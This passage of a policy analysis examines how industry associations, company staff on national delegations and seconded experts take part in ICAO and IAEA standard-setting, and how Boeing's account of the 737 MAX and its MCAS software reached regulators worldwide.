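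| Industry associations | 5 | IATA, International Source Suppliers and Producers Association (ISSPA), Tantalum-Niobium International Study Center (TIC), World Nuclear Association, WNTI |
| Occupational associations | 1 | IFALPA |
| Technical standards bodies | 1 | ISO |

Industry accounts for five of the thirteen observer organisations, five of the seven non-governmental ones, and seven of the sixteen people named as observers. The list includes no environmental group and no organisation for people who live near ports, railways or nuclear sites.

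The five associations do not all want the same thing. ISSPA represents companies that make radioactive sources for medicine and industry, and TIC represents the tantalum and niobium trade, whose ores can contain natural uranium and thorium. Both need carriers to accept their cargo, but some of IATA's airlines would rather not carry it. A rule that makes shipping easier for one group could leave another with more paperwork or liability, so counting their seats together overstates how united the industry is.

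The waste committee has a similar balance. The IAEA's *Members of the Waste Safety Standards Committee (WASSC) 2024‒2026* (2025) lists ten observer organisations, four of which represent industry: the World Nuclear Association, ISSPA, the European Nuclear Installations Safety Standards Initiative (ENISS) and European Utility Requirements (EUR), through which electricity companies agree on what they want from reactor designs. These four supply six of the thirteen observers. The others come from intergovernmental bodies, ISO and the International Commission on Radiological Protection, a scientific body that recommends dose limits. No environmental campaign group has a seat, although the UN Environment Programme does.

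The membership list for NUSSC, which reviews the standards on reactor design and operation, would be the most interesting, but a current version does not appear to be public. The IAEA's old committee page, *Review committees*, links to a NUSSC list for 2021–2023 and to a newer site for meetings from 2024. On the newer site, the IAEA's *Members* page has a menu entry for NUSSC's members but no openly available list of names. It would be risky to assume that NUSSC has the same balance as the transport and waste committees, since each draws different organisations.

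### What the associations do with their access

WNTI's *IAEA 48th Transport Safety Standards Committee (TRANSSC 48)*, a report on a June 2024 meeting, is the clearest account of an industry delegation at work. According to the report, 82 people registered, from 34 states and six observer organisations. The committee had 71 member states by WNTI's count, so fewer than half attended. WNTI had six people in the plenary, while the attending states averaged about two each.

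WNTI's delegates also attended three of the committee's technical expert groups, which examine regulatory questions in more detail and send recommendations to the plenary. These included the groups on operations and on criticality (how to prevent an accidental chain reaction in a package). In the radiation protection group, ISO's observer also represented WNTI's activities. He appears under ISO on the November 2025 list, so counting organisations can miss some of the industry's presence. WNTI's report also mentions two people who attended as part of the Canadian and Swiss delegations, but doesn't name their employers.

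A bigger team is useful mainly because the expert groups can meet at the same time, so WNTI could cover several while a state with one delegate has to choose. WNTI still cannot approve a text, and its six specialists may only have answered regulators' questions. But if a small group settles the technical details, a country that sent nobody to it will find them harder to challenge in the plenary.

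The World Nuclear Association, whose members range from uranium miners to reactor builders and utilities, took company staff to the transport committee's meeting of 16–19 June 2026. The World Nuclear Association (2026) reported that its delegation included the head of institutional relations at Orano, a French nuclear fuel company, and the chief operating officer of ALARA Logistics, who chairs the association's transport working group and presented its report. He described differing national rules, carriers and ports that refuse radioactive cargo, and problems with nuclear liability. The association also proposed a project on the outlook for nuclear transport and planned an event on refused shipments at the IAEA's next General Conference.

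The committee's agenda already included refused shipments and the transport of small modular reactors, which a factory could build in series and deliver to a site. The association may have helped to put these subjects on the agenda at earlier meetings, but regulators had their own reasons to discuss them. Hospitals, for example, depend on radioactive medicines that decay within days or hours. In its account, the association mentions no specific amendment to the transport regulations, so its contribution in June looks more like an attempt to set priorities than to rewrite a rule.

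The World Nuclear Association also has a radiological protection group that, according to the association's *Cross-Cutting Working Groups*, "channels the global industry's voice" to the radiation safety committee and other institutions. The group publishes position papers on disputed questions in the field.

The World Nuclear Association's *4th CORDEL Regional Workshop, May 2022* (2022) describes ENISS as the common channel through which licence holders from 16 European countries deal with the IAEA, the EU institutions and WENRA, the association of Western European nuclear regulators. ENISS members run power reactors, fuel reprocessing plants or large waste stores. An operator can therefore raise the same point through both ENISS and its own national consultation. If European regulators have already agreed a position within WENRA, operators will have had a chance to discuss that too.

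Power plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after the Chernobyl accident to review each other's plants and share information about things that have gone wrong. In September 2024 it was the only observer on the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of senior experts that advises the IAEA, according to the IAEA's *International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) Membership List* (2024). INSAG does not approve standards, but its representative was an observer at the CSS in the previous term, which gave WANO at most a weak, indirect connection to the CSS.

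NucNet's *IAEA Welcomes Prospect of Closer Cooperation With WANO* reported that the agency welcomed greater participation by WANO, particularly in developing safety standards. This makes sense because WANO's operators have direct experience of running reactors and of the mistakes people make with them. A regulator that refused to hear from them could write rules that work badly in a control room.

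### Small reactors and the industry track

The World Nuclear Association does much of its work on reactor design through its Cooperation in Reactor Design Evaluation and Licensing (CORDEL) group. A company that wants to sell the same reactor in several countries would prefer not to redesign it for each regulator. CORDEL looks for differences between national requirements and proposes ways for regulators to cooperate. The association's *Nuclear Deployment & Value Chain Working Groups* lists ENISS, EUR, WENRA and the International Electrotechnical Commission among the organisations connected with this work.

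CORDEL is also an observer at the SMR Regulators' Forum, where nuclear regulators discuss small modular reactors. The IAEA's *List of Members* (2025) for the forum names twelve countries and three observers: CORDEL, the European Commission's research centre and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. CORDEL is the only observer from outside government. The forum does not approve IAEA standards, but its members are deciding how to regulate designs that few countries have licensed, and a vendor would rather influence that discussion than try to change a settled national rule.

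Industry has a more formal part in the Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative, an IAEA programme to make it easier to deploy the same reactor design in several countries. The initiative has a regulatory track and a separate industry track. Its industry track comes under the Department of Nuclear Energy, the part of the agency that supports the use of the technology, rather than the department that runs the safety committees. Fischer, in *IAEA NHSI Industry Track Topical Group 2*, a presentation by an official in that department, set out four subjects:

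- what buyers want from a reactor, expressed as common high-level requirements
- common approaches to industrial codes and engineering standards
- experiments to test the computer codes used in design and safety analysis
- faster preparation of the institutions and infrastructure that a country needs for small reactors

The group on codes and standards has 44 participating organisations from 18 countries. The World Nuclear Association, which Fischer calls a "key partner", leads the group's work on engineering standards for the design and construction of small reactors. This is a larger role than it has at the IAEA's standards committees, where it is only an observer.

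The group's papers favour ordinary industrial parts and codes. One explains why mass-produced industrial parts are crucial for small reactors, and another why non-nuclear codes are important for harmonising them. The industry may well be right, since a valve that thousands of chemical plants use might have a better record than one built in small numbers for reactors, and special nuclear paperwork does not in itself make a valve safer. But a plant's safety case may depend on faults that the valve's ordinary customers never had to consider. Companies that would save money on parts are not best placed to decide alone whether those parts are safe enough for a reactor.

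Part of this work now goes to regulators through a joint document on items that take a long time to make, such as pressure vessels and heat exchangers. Countries have different inspection requirements for these items, and Fischer noted that no mechanism exists for approving inspections or oversight across jurisdictions. A factory making several vessels for different customers could therefore face a separate set of inspectors for each. The industry group sent questions to selected regulators in 2023, issued a working paper in 2024, and sent out another questionnaire in summer 2025 to map national practices. The industry and regulatory tracks planned their first drafting meeting for early 2026 and expected to publish in early 2027.

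The result will be an IAEA technical document, or TECDOC, which sets out information and methods but is not a safety standard, so it does not have to go through the fourteen steps. The safety committees can review documents from outside the standards series when the subjects overlap, but only if the Deputy Director General asks them to. A regulator with little experience of small reactors might still rely heavily on the TECDOC, and an IAEA technical officer could later cite it as a reason to revise a standard. By then, companies and regulators would have spent several years working out a common approach, and the committees would be reviewing a proposal based partly on that approach.

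## Who employs the experts on national delegations and in the secretariats?

Observer lists show only the company staff who attend a meeting for a trade association. A company's employee can also attend as a country's delegate, alternate (a delegate's deputy) or adviser, and then usually counts as part of the government's team. Observer lists also leave out experts who work in the ICAO and IAEA secretariats while someone else pays their salaries.

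### Company staff on ICAO delegations

The think tank InfluenceMap found in 2022 that more than 20 people representing states at ICAO's climate meetings worked for aviation or fossil-fuel firms, according to Eco-Business' *UN aviation body pushes back on transparency, influence concerns on sustainability talks*. An ICAO spokesperson replied that nobody tells ICAO whether a national representative also works for a company. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor disputed the figure, and ICAO could hardly have done either without knowing who employed the representatives.

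InfluenceMap's summary of the 2022 study does not explain how it identified the 20, but *Industry Influence on Aviation Hits Cruising Altitude*, a 2025 InfluenceMap report, suggests how it might have done so. The report describes searching LinkedIn for registered delegates because ICAO's attendance list gave no company affiliations. The searches found aviation and fossil-fuel employees in the working groups of CAEP, ICAO's environment committee. This method misses anyone without a profile and can give the wrong employer when a profile is out of date. It also cannot show what a government told its delegate to say.

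At CAEP's February 2025 meeting, InfluenceMap found eight state delegates who worked for aviation or fossil-fuel companies. According to the Irish Examiner's *Industry has executed a ‘corporate capture’ of UN aviation body*, another 72 people, or 31% of the total, represented trade associations. Adding the eight raises industry's share to 34%, so counting only observers understated its presence at this meeting by only about three percentage points. The eight made up about 6% of the people representing countries. The drop from "more than 20" in the 2022 study to eight is probably not a trend, because that study covered several meetings.

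Still, eight people on national delegations may matter more than eight extra observers, because a delegate may be able to present a position as the country's own.

Outsiders also have trouble identifying delegates' employers at the Assembly, ICAO's largest meeting. ICAO's *List of Delegates* (2025) for the autumn Assembly gives each person's name, job title and position on the delegation, but has no column for employers. It lists four of Canada's advisers only as "President" or "President & CEO", without naming an organisation. Some job titles do reveal the employer. Cameroon's delegates included the director of Douala airport and the general manager of Airports of Cameroon, and two of Angola's advisers came from a company called ATO & OC. The list does not show who drafts Standards.

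### Company staff on IAEA delegations

The IAEA is more open about who employs delegates. Its *List of Participants* (2024) for the General Conference gives employers as the delegations report them. Eight of Argentina's eleven advisers came from the companies CONUAR, which makes reactor fuel, and INVAP, which builds research reactors. Belarus brought three people from its nuclear power plant. Belgium's delegation included an expert from a unit of Saint-Gobain, the French materials company, and a representative of AGORIA, a federation of technology companies.

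The General Conference does not approve safety standards, and some of these people probably came to find customers. Several of the six people from INVAP worked in its nuclear business department.

Technical meetings are closer to the standards work. The IAEA holds them so that specialists can exchange information, and the results may feed into its technical documents. The IAEA's list of nominees for one such meeting in 2022 has more than 100 names. The table shows the nominees from four countries.

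| Country | Nominees | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| France | 9 | Orano (6), the atomic energy commission CEA (2), the waste agency ANDRA (1) |
| Russia | 8 | Afrikantov OKBM (3), NIKIET (1), IPPE (1), TENEX (1), the nuclear safety centre SEC NRS (2) |
| United Kingdom | 8 | Nuclear Transport Solutions (5), Nuclear Waste Services (1), National Nuclear Laboratory (1), Environment Agency (1) |
| Netherlands | 3 | The nuclear regulator ANVS (3) |

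Orano, the French nuclear fuel company, supplied two-thirds of France's nominees, and none came from the French nuclear regulator. All three Dutch nominees worked for the Dutch nuclear regulator. Canada's six nominees included an employee of Moltex, a reactor developer, and the United States nominated someone from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American nuclear industry's trade association.

So governments do nominate company staff to represent them when the IAEA asks for specialists. The list is much weaker evidence about the Safety Standards Committees. A government might send an Orano engineer to a discussion among specialists but reserve its committee seat for an official, though company staff could still attend as supporting experts. Checking employers on the committees' full attendance lists for each meeting would show whether company staff take part.

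### When the state owns the company

Most of the companies in the table belong to governments. The French state owns most of Orano. OKBM, NIKIET, IPPE and TENEX belong to Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, and Nuclear Transport Solutions is part of a British public body. Six of France's nine nominees came from industry if "industry" means any nuclear business, but none did if it means only private companies.

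The same problem arises with the French electricity company EDF, the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) and state airlines. Researchers will find many industry employees on national delegations if they count these companies' staff as industry, and far fewer if they count them as government. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but a percentage for industry's share means little unless researchers state how they classified these staff.

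It is not clear that state ownership makes a delegation's position worse for the public. A government that owns a reactor would bear the political and financial consequences of an accident, so it may care more about safety than a private shareholder would. But it also pays for any expensive new requirement. The ministry that owns the company can oppose the requirement inside government, and that opposition then becomes part of the national position without any outside lobbying. Rosatom carries out government functions as well as running a business, so it may be impossible to say whether one of its employees speaks for Russia or for the company.

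Disclosing employers would help less in these cases, since everyone at an IAEA meeting knows that Rosatom is Russia's state nuclear company. It would be more useful to know whether the country's safety regulator agreed with what the country's delegate said.

The Chicago Convention bars anyone with a financial interest in an international air service from representing a state on the Council. The bar applies to individuals, so a civil servant from a ministry that owns the national airline would probably still be eligible. It does not cover delegates to the Assembly or to expert groups.

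### Cost-free experts at the IAEA

A secondee works in an international secretariat while a government or another sponsor bears the cost. The IAEA calls such people cost-free experts, and the IAEA's *Cost-Free Experts* (2019) describes three arrangements:

- Type A experts join the staff. The IAEA pays them with money from the donor state, for one or two years at first and for up to seven years in all, counting any other service at the agency.
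- Type B experts receive their salaries directly from the donor state and can stay for up to three years.
- Type C experts work on similar terms to type B, but the IAEA shares the cost. This arrangement is for donors from developing countries whose currencies are not convertible.

The IAEA writes to possible donors when it needs an expert, or a state offers to fund one and the IAEA checks whether it needs one. For a type A post, the donor should propose at least three qualified candidates, and the IAEA interviews those who are eligible. The IAEA's web page *Cost-free experts* advises people who want such a job to ask their own foreign ministry, because the donor countries select the candidates.

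The IAEA's guide sets requirements for education and experience but does not require candidates to be civil servants. A government could therefore propose an engineer from a utility or a reactor vendor. For types B and C, the guide refers to experts provided by "donor States or institutions" without defining "institution", although a state is expected to make the formal commitment.

Type A experts may not take instructions from any government or outside authority. They also may not manage, supervise, represent the agency, formulate policy or make decisions. The guide leaves the conditions for types B and C to the individual contract. The type A limits are sensible, but an expert who expects to return to an employer has a reason to avoid annoying it, even if it sends no instructions. Experts can also affect a text without any power to decide on it, for instance by preparing the first draft.

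The best-documented group worked in the Department of Safeguards, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, rather than on safety standards. According to SSTS's *Cost-Free Experts* (2004), a US policy document, an American programme had sponsored more than 170 such experts since 1977, recruiting partly through the US national laboratories. This shows how heavily a department can rely on borrowed staff from one country, but it is not a sign of commercial influence.

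Recent totals are harder to find. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) counts 1,136 regular professional staff in June 2025 and 280 consultants, up from 248 two years earlier. Governments also paid for 57 early-career junior professional officers during those two years. Information on cost-free experts is on a portal for member states.

IAEA consultants are supposed to work as individuals and not for any company or institution. The General Conference has asked the agency to make sure that using them does not create conflicts of interest or commercial advantage. The agency has since strengthened its contracts on this point and says it warns hiring managers to look for conflicts. Its staffing report does not list consultants' other clients, so outsiders have to rely on those managers to catch conflicts.

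### Secondees at ICAO

ICAO had 83 secondees at the end of 2024, up from 67 two years earlier, alongside 652 staff and 187 consultants and contractors (ICAO 2025). Secondees made up about 9% of this workforce. ICAO paid 13 of the secondees from money their sponsors had put into a trust fund. The other 70 were "gratis" personnel, whose own employers kept paying them.

A secondee's sponsor at ICAO can be a government, an international organisation outside the UN's common staff system, or an "educational, scientific, research, or other institution" (ICAO, 2022). Individuals need a sponsor to apply on their behalf, according to ICAO's *Applying and Eligibility*. ICAO's *Administrative Instructions on Secondment* (2014) gives a national non-governmental organisation as an example of a sponsor. A trade association could plausibly fit that description, and "other institution" might even cover a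 company.

A commercial sponsor would still have to pass review by the Council. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2019), which reviews UN organisations, described a committee of four Council representatives that examined secondment agreements before the Council's president made the final decision. The inspectors thought this involved the Council too much in day-to-day management. They may have been right that it was inefficient, but the committee is also the obvious place to object to an unsuitable sponsor.

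ICAO's secondees may not take outside instructions or make policy or financial decisions. They sign a conflict-of-interest declaration and must tell their supervisor at once if a conflict arises. ICAO advertises most openings on its public website but posts the signed agreements on the Council's website, so governments on the Council can check who sponsors each secondee more easily than journalists can.

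In 2022 ICAO's spokesperson told Eco-Business that the agency had a "robust" procedure for reporting and investigating doubts about its staff's neutrality. Three years earlier, the Joint Inspection Unit had found that ICAO lacked a professional investigation function. ICAO may have fixed this by 2022, but its own description doesn't show that the procedure works.

### Moves between industry and the secretariats

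Many officials in both secretariats will eventually need another employer. At the end of 2024, 71% of ICAO's staff had fixed-term appointments. The IAEA lost 249 regular professional staff in the two years to June 2025 and appointed 175. The employers who want departing engineers' skills will often be regulators, laboratories and companies in the same industry, and new recruits presumably come from the same places.

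ICAO and IAEA staffing reports don't show how often people move between industry and the secretariats. They count staff in great detail by nationality, grade and sex, because governments care about their share of the jobs, but they don't record previous employers or where staff go next. A handful of well-known careers would not be enough to estimate the rate, since people tend to notice the moves that look suspicious.

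Under ICAO's secondment policy, former secondees must wait six months before ICAO will consider their applications for paid jobs there, although junior professional officers are exempt. The policy sets no waiting period before a secondee goes to work for an airline or a manufacturer. ICAO expects sponsoring governments to take their secondees back, which would delay such a move, but that expectation doesn't cover people whose employer was never a government.

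### Why the organisations accept borrowed experts

The best argument for these practices is that the alternatives may be worse. ICAO's staff in established posts fell from 541 to 505 between 2022 and 2024, and ICAO told its members that it was turning to secondees and consultants to meet growing demands. The IAEA had 199 vacancies among 1,335 regular professional posts in June 2025, partly because of budget constraints. Without borrowed experts, both agencies would have to drop work, do it with less knowledge or accept more finished drafts from outside. Similarly, a country with few specialists of its own must choose between sending a company's engineer and sending an official who cannot follow the discussion.

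The argument that expertise is scarce works better for secondees than for delegates. A secondee at ICAO has signed a declaration, reports to an ICAO supervisor and cannot decide policy. A company employee on a national delegation may speak for a country, and ICAO says it does not know who the employer is. Scarce expertise is a good reason to let that person attend, but it does not justify leaving the employer off the list.

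Even a complete list of employers would not show how much these experts influenced the standards. Measuring that would also require the delegates' instructions and a record of who said what. At CAEP, where InfluenceMap found eight of these experts, the meeting report does not name the speakers.

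## How did Boeing's account of the 737 MAX reach regulators around the world?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Many countries had let the aircraft fly largely because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved it, and the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing's employees. Boeing's account of the aircraft therefore reached many governments, few of which examined it closely. It is less clear that ICAO, or Boeing's access to it, had much to do with this.

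### What ICAO requires and what states choose

ICAO calls the country with jurisdiction over an aircraft's designer the state of design. That country's aviation authority examines the design first and, if satisfied, issues a type certificate for the model. Other countries then make their own decisions, and ICAO's rules give them a good deal of freedom.

| Decision | Who makes it | What ICAO's rules require |
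|---|---|---|
| Approving the design | State of design (for the MAX, the United States) | Evidence that the design meets a suitable airworthiness code |
| Accepting the design elsewhere | Each country that registers the aircraft | Satisfactory evidence, which can come from the country's own review or from the state of design |
| Certifying an individual aircraft | The country that registers it | A certificate of airworthiness for international flights |
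| Recognising that certificate abroad | The countries the aircraft visits | Recognition, if the rules behind the certificate meet ICAO's minimum |

The last duty comes from Article 33 of the Chicago Convention. When an Ethiopian 737 MAX flew to Kenya, Kenya had to recognise its Ethiopian certificate if the article's condition was met. But the article did not oblige Ethiopia to rely on the FAA's type certificate. Ethiopia could have reviewed the design itself, though it would have needed a large team of specialists to do so properly.

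The design rules in ICAO's Annex 8, on airworthiness, are mostly broad objectives. National codes supply the detail, such as how to show that a failure is rare enough. In practice, therefore, Boeing had to satisfy the American code, and the FAA decided whether it had.

Authorities with enough specialists usually do their own limited review, called a validation, before accepting another country's design certificate. The United States has bilateral agreements on validation with the European Union, Canada and Brazil, among others. Under these agreements, the validating authority concentrates on unusual features and differences between the two sets of rules, and accepts the first authority's findings on most of the rest. ICAO does not require these agreements. Governments sign them because repeating thousands of findings would cost a lot and probably catch little if the first authority did its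 job.

### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a company's own staff make some findings of compliance on its behalf. The FAA's version for companies is called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing wrote certification plans that set out which rules applied and how it would show compliance. The FAA decided which plans and findings it would handle itself, and members of Boeing's ODA unit, who represented the FAA while remaining Boeing employees, approved the others.

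Most aviation authorities delegate some of this work, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up the review after the second crash, with an independent chair and 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Its members thought extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved, but found that the FAA had not stayed closely involved with the MAX.

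The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans. It later handed over more, including safety documents it had first kept for itself, some of them on the flight control software involved in both crashes. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45. That ratio overstates the imbalance, because the unit was supposed to do most of the checking. More worryingly, only 24 of the 45 were engineers. They had to audit the unit and make the FAA's own findings across five Boeing aircraft programmes, with two technical staff assigned to each.

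The unit's members also had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. A member with a concern first had to try to settle it inside the unit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's guidelines allowed members to contact FAA engineers directly only to clarify a documented method of showing compliance, and required them to give the unit a summary of the conversation afterward.

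### How MCAS grew

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and placed them differently. It added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with those earlier models, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). When the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

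MCAS also helped the aircraft pass certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that without it, the design risked failing the FAA's requirements for manoeuvring at high speed. Boeing at first designed MCAS only for high-speed manoeuvres, especially steadily tightening turns. Flight tests then showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall (when the wing loses lift at too great an angle of attack), so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. Two senior managers approved the redesign in March 2016.

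The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so it has to move further. Boeing raised the limit on one MCAS activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it could now run for about nine seconds before stopping by itself, instead of little more than two. This made the pilots' reaction time far more important. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise a fault in one second and react three seconds later. The stabiliser would move just over one degree in those four seconds, and Boeing expected a pilot to cope with that.

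The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA's reaction times. Boeing had contrary evidence from a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and described the result as "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on a reading from only one. A member of Boeing's ODA unit asked in 2015 whether this made MCAS vulnerable to a single sensor failure, but Boeing kept the design. After the crashes, the FAA (2021) reviewed the aircraft and listed the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second.

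Boeing's safety assessment should have caught these problems, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found several weaknesses in it:

- Boeing did not update the assessment when it added low speeds, because it considered high speed the critical case. The assessment stopped at Revision C of the software requirements, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.
- Boeing analysed the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor combined with a false reading from the other. It had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not revisit the analysis after adding MCAS, and it did not examine a false reading from one sensor alone.
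- Boeing concluded that several unwanted activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would fully correct the stabiliser after each.

Boeing's probability calculation was also lenient. A failure that Boeing classed as "hazardous" could have a probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the chance of an MCAS failure by one in a thousand, the chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres, so the failure itself could be as likely as one in ten thousand. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the FAA had meant the one-in-a-thousand figure for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. Neither accident aircraft was in an extreme manoeuvre when a false sensor reading first set off MCAS, so the rarity of such manoeuvres gave no protection.

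### What Boeing left out of the manual and the training

Pilots could not compensate for MCAS because they did not know about it. Boeing had described the system in a draft of the crew operations manual, but asked the FAA to agree to remove the description. It made this request hours after the managers approved the low-speed redesign, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who approved the removal learned of the redesign only after the first crash, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the request with the approval of the redesign.

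The committee had stronger evidence of intent from 2013. According to the minutes of a Boeing meeting that June, emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". The employees planned to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and a member of the ODA unit agreed. The committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA about the plan, or that any of the four unit members who knew about the ten-second simulator result passed it on. It acknowledged that not every such omission broke FAA rules. Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, for example.

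Boeing wanted pilots to be able to move to the MAX with "level B" training, which they can do on a computer without a simulator. This saves airlines money and makes the aircraft easier to sell. The FAA worried that the combined effect of all the changes might require more training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for considering combined effects and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer on 26 January 2016, two months before the redesign. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the group that set the training requirements then had too little information about MCAS to assess what training pilots needed.

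In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year, which leaves open how much responsibility he bore personally but does not undo the company's admission.

### What Europe, Canada and Brazil asked

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Transport Canada and Brazil's ANAC accepted the MAX before the first crash. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, EASA and Transport Canada also reviewed Boeing's process for preventing design errors. They therefore did not rely solely on the FAA's certificate.

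EASA had recommended that Boeing submit, as part of the certification evidence, its analysis of how single and multiple failures would affect the whole aircraft. Boeing kept the analysis as an internal document instead. An outside engineer reading it might have noticed that nobody had examined the effects of a single false sensor reading, but because of the gaps described above, submitting it would not necessarily have exposed the MCAS problem.

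EASA also knew about a limitation in the aircraft's trim controls, which pilots use to adjust the stabiliser. It noted in its certification papers that the electric switches might not be enough in some unusual conditions and that pilots might then have to turn a wheel by hand. EASA accepted the design on the understanding that procedures and training would explain this. The issue was separate from MCAS, but it could make an MCAS failure harder to handle, because the wheel becomes harder to turn at high speed when the stabiliser is far out of position.

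Canada had a particular reason to question Boeing's assumptions about training. Boeing expected MAX pilots to have experience on the previous 737, but the MAX was the first 737 model Air Canada had bought. The Joint Authorities Technical Review cited the airline as an example of why this assumption was unwarranted. Transport Canada's review of the design process evidently did not lead Boeing to drop the assumption.

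ANAC appears to have gone further than the others on training. Its own evaluation listed MCAS among the differences that pilots had to learn, so at least one foreign regulator knew the software existed. But a regulator could know about MCAS without knowing that one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing had spread the description of MCAS across several documents, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even FAA engineers would not have learned its inputs and limits from them. A foreign authority that started from the same documents would have had at least as much trouble understanding the system.

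A limited validation also depends on someone identifying what is new. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS novel, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version of it. As a result, the feature that most needed a second look was not on the list of items to review. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's members did consider MCAS novel, because it differed from the tanker's version in important ways.

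### The crashes and the groundings

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor the day before, and its false readings caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. That flight's captain reported several warnings after landing but did not mention the switches, so the next crew lacked this crucial information.

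The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which gives this account, also describes poor record-keeping at the company that had repaired the sensor, so Boeing's design was not the only problem. But an airliner should be able to survive a faulty sensor and an incomplete log entry.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November that required airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to their flight manuals. Regulators elsewhere had to decide whether that was enough, with limited access to Boeing's data and to the accident investigation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review described such authorities as "reliant on the State of Design to act in their interest". ICAO's Annex 13, on accident investigation, bars participants from sharing findings without the consent of the investigating state. This rule protects investigations, but it also left other countries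 more dependent on the FAA.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. A sensor had failed shortly after take-off, and MCAS activated four times. China grounded the MAX on 11 March and the EU on 12 March, while the FAA was still telling other authorities that the aircraft was airworthy. Canada followed on the morning of 13 March, and the FAA grounded the aircraft later that day.

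These governments had accepted the American certificate, but they could still ban the aircraft from their airspace without permission from ICAO or the FAA. They had earlier chosen to rely on the FAA, which was reasonable given its record. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the 2019 review's findings as a blow to the FAA's long-standing position as the leading aviation authority.

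### Was this influence through ICAO?

Showing that Boeing's influence worked through ICAO would require identifying a Standard, procedure or decision that Boeing or its trade association changed and that helped the MAX win approval. The official investigations identified none, but this is limited evidence because they examined Boeing and the FAA and were not looking for influence at ICAO. The FAA official who chaired ICAO's Airworthiness Panel took over only in 2019, two years after the FAA certified the MAX. The failure can also be explained by the investigations' findings, without lobbying at ICAO.

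The FAA's own failures explain much of how Boeing's account reached other regulators. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to design changes that improved safety. The group made this judgement with hindsight, but it included FAA staff. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* similarly found that limits in FAA guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

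The inspector general also noted that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, according to AVweb. That doesn't rule out concealing something important, because a company can follow the required steps and still describe a new system in a way that attracts less scrutiny. The 2013 minutes suggest Boeing's employees planned to do this. Concealment and weak oversight also reinforced each other. Boeing would have found it harder to withhold information from FAA engineers who were more involved, and the FAA could have managed better with few staff if Boeing had been open.

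A lack of resources may explain the decisions of small authorities abroad, but not EASA's, since EASA had specialists and a large aircraft industry to regulate. EASA missed the problem mainly because it divided the work with the FAA, and the FAA had delegated part of its share to Boeing. More engineers at the Ethiopian and Indonesian regulators would have helped only if they had been able to see the detailed analyses that Boeing did not give even to the FAA.

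The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called the FAA's conduct "regulatory capture". It had evidence of a pattern, including cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, one of them over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. The FAA also accepted Boeing's argument that a modern crew alerting system would be impractical and too expensive on the MAX. The committee's staff all worked for one party, but the Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, also criticised the FAA. Its staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. The OECD's stricter definition of capture requires consistent or repeated decisions against the public interest. The evidence that the FAA's oversight of Boeing meets this definition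 is fairly strong, but it has little bearing on whether ICAO was captured.

In two cases, texts that industry helped to write were better than what Boeing and the FAA did. Boeing had chosen to follow a recommended practice from SAE International, the engineering standards body, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found numerous instances in which Boeing's process fell short of it. In 2001, an FAA advisory group with industry members recommended updating the rule on system safety, but the FAA had not done so by the time it certified the MAX.

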